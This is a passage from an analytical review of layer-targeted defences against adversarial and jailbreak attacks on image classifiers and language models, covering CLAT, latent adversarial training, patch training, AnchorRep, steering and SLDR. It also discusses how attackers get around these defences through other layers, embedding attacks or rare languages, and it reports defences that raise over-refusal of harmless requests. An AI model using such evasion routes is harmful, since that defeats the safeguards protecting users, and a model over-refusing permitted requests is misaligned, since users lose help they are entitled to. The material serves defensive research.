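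On CIFAR-10, CLAT raised five networks' accuracy under attack by 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points, and their accuracy on clean images by 1.0 to 2.4 points, compared with 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. The gains were similar under a stronger set of attacks that the training had not used. CLAT changed between 0.6% of a network's weights and 5.2%, the share in ResNet-18, which is above the paper's headline figure of under 4%.

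To test the ranking, Gopal and colleagues also trained randomly chosen layers and the layers with the lowest criticality. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary adversarial training | Random layers | Least critical layers | Most critical layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 58.2% | 51.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 51.4% | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 55.4% |

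The most critical layers beat random ones by 4 to 9 points, but this probably exaggerates the value of the ranking. Random layers should normally do better than the least critical ones, yet they did much worse, so something other than criticality must have held them back. The researchers picked the best number of layers for the least critical version and may not have tuned the random version as carefully. The gap of 1.4 to 2.5 points between the most and least critical layers is a better estimate, and it accounts for more than half of CLAT's gain in each network. The rest came from the training method, regardless of which layers were chosen.

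The researchers had to rank the layers again every ten epochs. When they kept the original selection throughout, accuracy under attack fell to 57.0% for DenseNet-121 and 54.2% for ResNet-50, lower than with ordinary adversarial training. In ResNet-50, the most critical layers were 34, 41 and 48 after 70 epochs; 48, 3 and 36 after 80; and 36, 2 and 40 after 90. Gopal and colleagues suggest that criticality comes from the architecture, because networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar rankings. But the ranking changed during training even though the architecture stayed the same.

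### Perturbing hidden states during training

CLAT changes the input and trains a few layers to resist the disturbance. A defender can instead inject the disturbance at layer $\ell$ and train the model to give the right output anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(w(\phi_\ell(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is the model up to layer $\ell$ and $w$ is the rest of the model. The inner search finds the most damaging injection, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. The defender needs no examples of the text that would cause the failure. Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. used this approach in 2024 and called it latent adversarial training.

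The formula doesn't say which layer to perturb. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, chose the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe its hidden states. To estimate it, they divided each hidden state's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is $I$, this ratio $\mu$ follows the distribution

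$$f(\mu) = I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}$$

and the average of $\ln\mu$ is $1/I$. If the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, $I$ is about 1.4. If it is only 5% further, $I$ is about 20.

Altinisik and colleagues argue that ordinary hidden states lie on a surface with few dimensions inside a much larger space, so a disturbance will probably push a hidden state off that surface. They argue that training on such disturbances improves resistance the most.

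In BERT and RoBERTa, the last layer had the lowest intrinsic dimension. Adversarial training on that layer improved BERT's resistance to attack by 8.6%, 15.7% and 28.8% on three text-classification datasets. It took 25% to 33% of the usual GPU time, because computing each perturbation did not require a backward pass through the whole network.

In the text-generating models LLaMA-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B, the first layer had the lowest intrinsic dimension, so the method becomes ordinary adversarial training and gives defenders no new layer to try. The first layer may also be a poor choice. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, training at a layer between 8 and 16 worked much better than training at the embedding.

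### Training where attacks have succeeded

Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, the defence in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, uses attack results to choose which layers to perturb during training. It starts from the successful injections in ASABench, which are listed with the layer where each attack worked. Gu and colleagues injected a random perturbation at that layer and trained the model to give its original safe reply. They trained for 20 steps on 60% of the examples and kept the rest for testing.

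They then averaged the trained weights with the original ones. They gave the trained weights the largest share, up to 50%, that lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by no more than 5 points. The table shows the attack success rate at each model's most vulnerable layer, along with accuracy on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Share of trained weights | Attack success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
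|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 20% | 33% → 20% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50% | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 30% | 44% → 25% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 20% | 40% → 20% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

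Attacks became less successful in all six models. The success rate fell most, by 32 and 23 points, in the two models that kept half of the trained weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could keep only a tenth, and its success rate fell by 5 points. Damage to other abilities therefore limited how much protection a model received.

The experiment doesn't show that fragile layers are the right ones to train, because Gu and colleagues didn't train another copy with perturbations at random layers, or with the same safe replies and no perturbation. Either kind of training might have lowered the success rate too. They tested mathematics and everyday knowledge but not whether the model refused more harmless requests, which can happen when a model trains on refusals.

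### One layer can make a large difference

*AnchorRep* describes a defence against attacks that transfer from other models. It compares how the defended model and a second, frozen model represent the same harmful requests at one layer, then trains an adapter in the defended model to make those representations less similar, as measured by CKA. The training also pushes harmful requests towards refusal and keeps harmless ones close to their original hidden states. With the target layer halfway through the network, the defence reduced the success rate of 2,000 transferred attacks on Mistral-7B from about 36% to 1%. The attacks rarely succeeded against the other four models tested, even without the defence.

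In a sweep over target layers in Mistral-7B, the collapse occurred at 43% to 47% of depth, but only with early settings. Those settings pushed towards refusal about five times as hard as the final ones and did about a fifth as much to preserve ordinary answers.

| Depth of target layer | Garbled replies, early settings | Garbled replies, final settings | Change in over-refusal, final settings |
|---|---|---|---|
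| 25% | 12% | 0% | +52 points |
| 37.5% | 13% | 0.1% | −2 points |
| 43.75% | 53% | 0% | +10 points |
| 46.9% | 97% | 0% | +51 points |
| 50% | 0–1% | 0% | +4 points |
| 53.1% | 3% | 0% | +16 points |
| 56.25% | 3% | 0% | +50 points |
| 62.5% | 4% | 0.1% | −2 points |

With the final settings, the text stayed readable at every depth, but at some depths the model refused far more harmless requests. The paper concludes that 50% is the best depth, although 37.5% had no successful attacks and looks just as good on these figures. But the published results for 37.5% and 62.5% are identical on all four measures of usefulness, so one row may be a copying error.

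The comparison is also biased towards 50% depth, because the researchers tested every depth with the settings of the final version, which targets the layer at 50%. Each result comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B twice with the target at 50%, over-refusal fell by 8 points in one run and 28 in the other, so some of the differences between neighbouring layers could be noise.

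The results for Llama-3-8B are harder to dismiss, and they show that a defence aimed at the wrong layer can be worse than no defence. When the defence targeted layer 16, 0% to 2% of attacks succeeded, depending on which model they came from. When it targeted layer 15, 13% to 22% succeeded, compared with about 2.5% for the undefended model. Over-refusal also fell by 36 points, so the training had probably made the model more compliant in general.

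Where to put the adapters is a separate choice from which layer to target. *AnchorRep* normally places adapters in all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. Keeping only those in layers 12 to 20 raised attack success to between 31% and 44%. But attack success was only 0.3% with adapters in eight middle layers at four times the rank, which kept the total capacity the same as in the full set. The first setup therefore probably failed because it had too little capacity, not because the adapters were in the wrong layers. Labiosa and colleagues' adapters had done the most harm in the middle layers, so the best place for an adapter depends on what it has to learn.

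### A good layer may not stay good

A layer that works well at first can become a poor choice after the model changes. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by steering. They trained a small network to move hidden states from those typical of unsafe replies towards those typical of safe ones, and applied it at one layer while the model ran. They then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 ordinary, harmless instructions and reused the steering network unchanged. The table gives the success rate of a role-play attack.

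| Defence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 39.3% |
| Steering at layer 8 | 7.7% | 71.2% |
| Steering at layer 16 | 15.3% | 9.9% |

Before fine-tuning, layer 8 was a better place to steer than layer 16, and steering there also caused less over-refusal. After fine-tuning, steering at layer 8 made the model much easier to attack than not steering. With a second type of attack, the success rate rose by 24 points at layer 8 and by 12 at layer 16, so layer 16 was again more stable.

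Guan and colleagues chose layer 16 from four candidates in the second half of the network, and tested layer 8 only after a wider sweep made it look promising. The result covers only two layers in one model, so it doesn't show that middle layers generally last longer. In Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of the role-play attack rose from 12% to 93% after the same fine-tuning, even though the researchers used the layer that did best in their first sweep.

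### Some layers weaken refusal

Most rankings record how much a layer matters but not in which direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, measured both. They made one layer's weights 10% or 20% larger, then smaller by the same fraction, and counted how often the model refused harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill time". If $c_\ell^{+}(\alpha)$ and $c_\ell^{-}(\alpha)$ are the numbers of refusals after enlarging and shrinking the weights by a fraction $\alpha$, the layer's score is

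$$\kappa_\ell = \max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_\ell^{+}(\alpha)-c_\ell^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

A score of +200 could mean that the model refused 20 more requests when the weights were 10% larger than when they were 10% smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13 scored +200 and layer 12 scored −185. A ranking that ignored the signs would put these layers next to each other at the top, but if a defender strengthened both, the effects might partly cancel.

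The formula is biased against layers with large negative values because it keeps the larger of two signed numbers. A layer with values of −300 and +10 would score +10 and look unimportant. Taking the value furthest from zero would avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues used the scores to repair models fine-tuned on data containing harmful examples. They trained adapters only at the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe replies. The adapters switch on only when a request's hidden state resembles those of known harmful requests, which protects the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

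The repair worked very well on requests similar to those in training, but the choice of layers made little difference. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic judge found unsafe.

| Layers repaired | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Lowest-scoring layer only | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring layer only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other layers instead | 0.9% | 0.2% |

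In Mistral-7B, repairing other layers also removed almost all the unsafe replies. The percentages are multiples of 0.1, so the test may have used 1,000 requests. If so, repairing the two selected layers left one fewer unsafe reply than repairing the others in Mistral-7B, and seven fewer in Qwen2.5-7B. The scores may still help a defender get the same result while changing fewer layers, but showing this would require comparing the selected pair with random pairs.

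Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layers with three others. Their top ten had four, four and two layers in common with the top tens of the other rankings. Two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share about three on average, so the agreement was no better than chance.

### Does the weakness move to another layer?

If a defender hardens only some layers, an attacker can target a different one. Suppose attacks on three layers succeed 60%, 45% and 20% of the time, and training lowers the first rate to 10%. The average falls from 42% to 25%, but an attacker who can choose the layer still succeeds 45% of the time. The defender therefore needs to measure every layer again after training to find the highest success rate.

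Results from image classifiers give some reason to expect such a shift. The most critical layers changed during CLAT's training, and training a fixed selection backfired. Siddiqui and Breuel also found that retraining only the late layers on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures gave no resistance to new attacks. Gopal and colleagues tested the finished networks with new attacks on the output, which can exploit a weakness at any depth. CLAT still improved accuracy under these attacks, so any weakness that moved did not cancel the benefit. They did not try attacks aimed at each hidden layer.

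Gu and colleagues tested every layer again after their training. The most vulnerable layer changed in all six models, including the base versions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, it moved from layer 27 to layer 14. But attacks on the new weakest layer succeeded less often than attacks on the old one had before training. The table above already accounts for this change, because its success rates after training are for the new weakest layer. The training probably avoided a larger shift because its examples came from every layer where an attack had worked, not just the most vulnerable one.

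This is useful evidence against the objection, but only for random perturbations like those used in training. The researchers did not report testing the hardened models against their gradient-guided attack, which was usually stronger. They also did not report a new any-layer rate, so different layers might still fail on different requests.

*AnchorRep* shows more clearly how an attacker can get around a defence at one depth. It tested five kinds of attack directly on the defended models, and the defence lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. But attacks that adjusted the embedding vectors still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models. The defence lowered those rates by only 4 and 8 points, even though it targeted the middle layer, which every change to the embeddings must pass through.

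An attacker may not need to change layers. Zhang and colleagues tested their repaired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmful requests in a language that is rare in such models' training data, and 61.5% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 66.8% without the repair.
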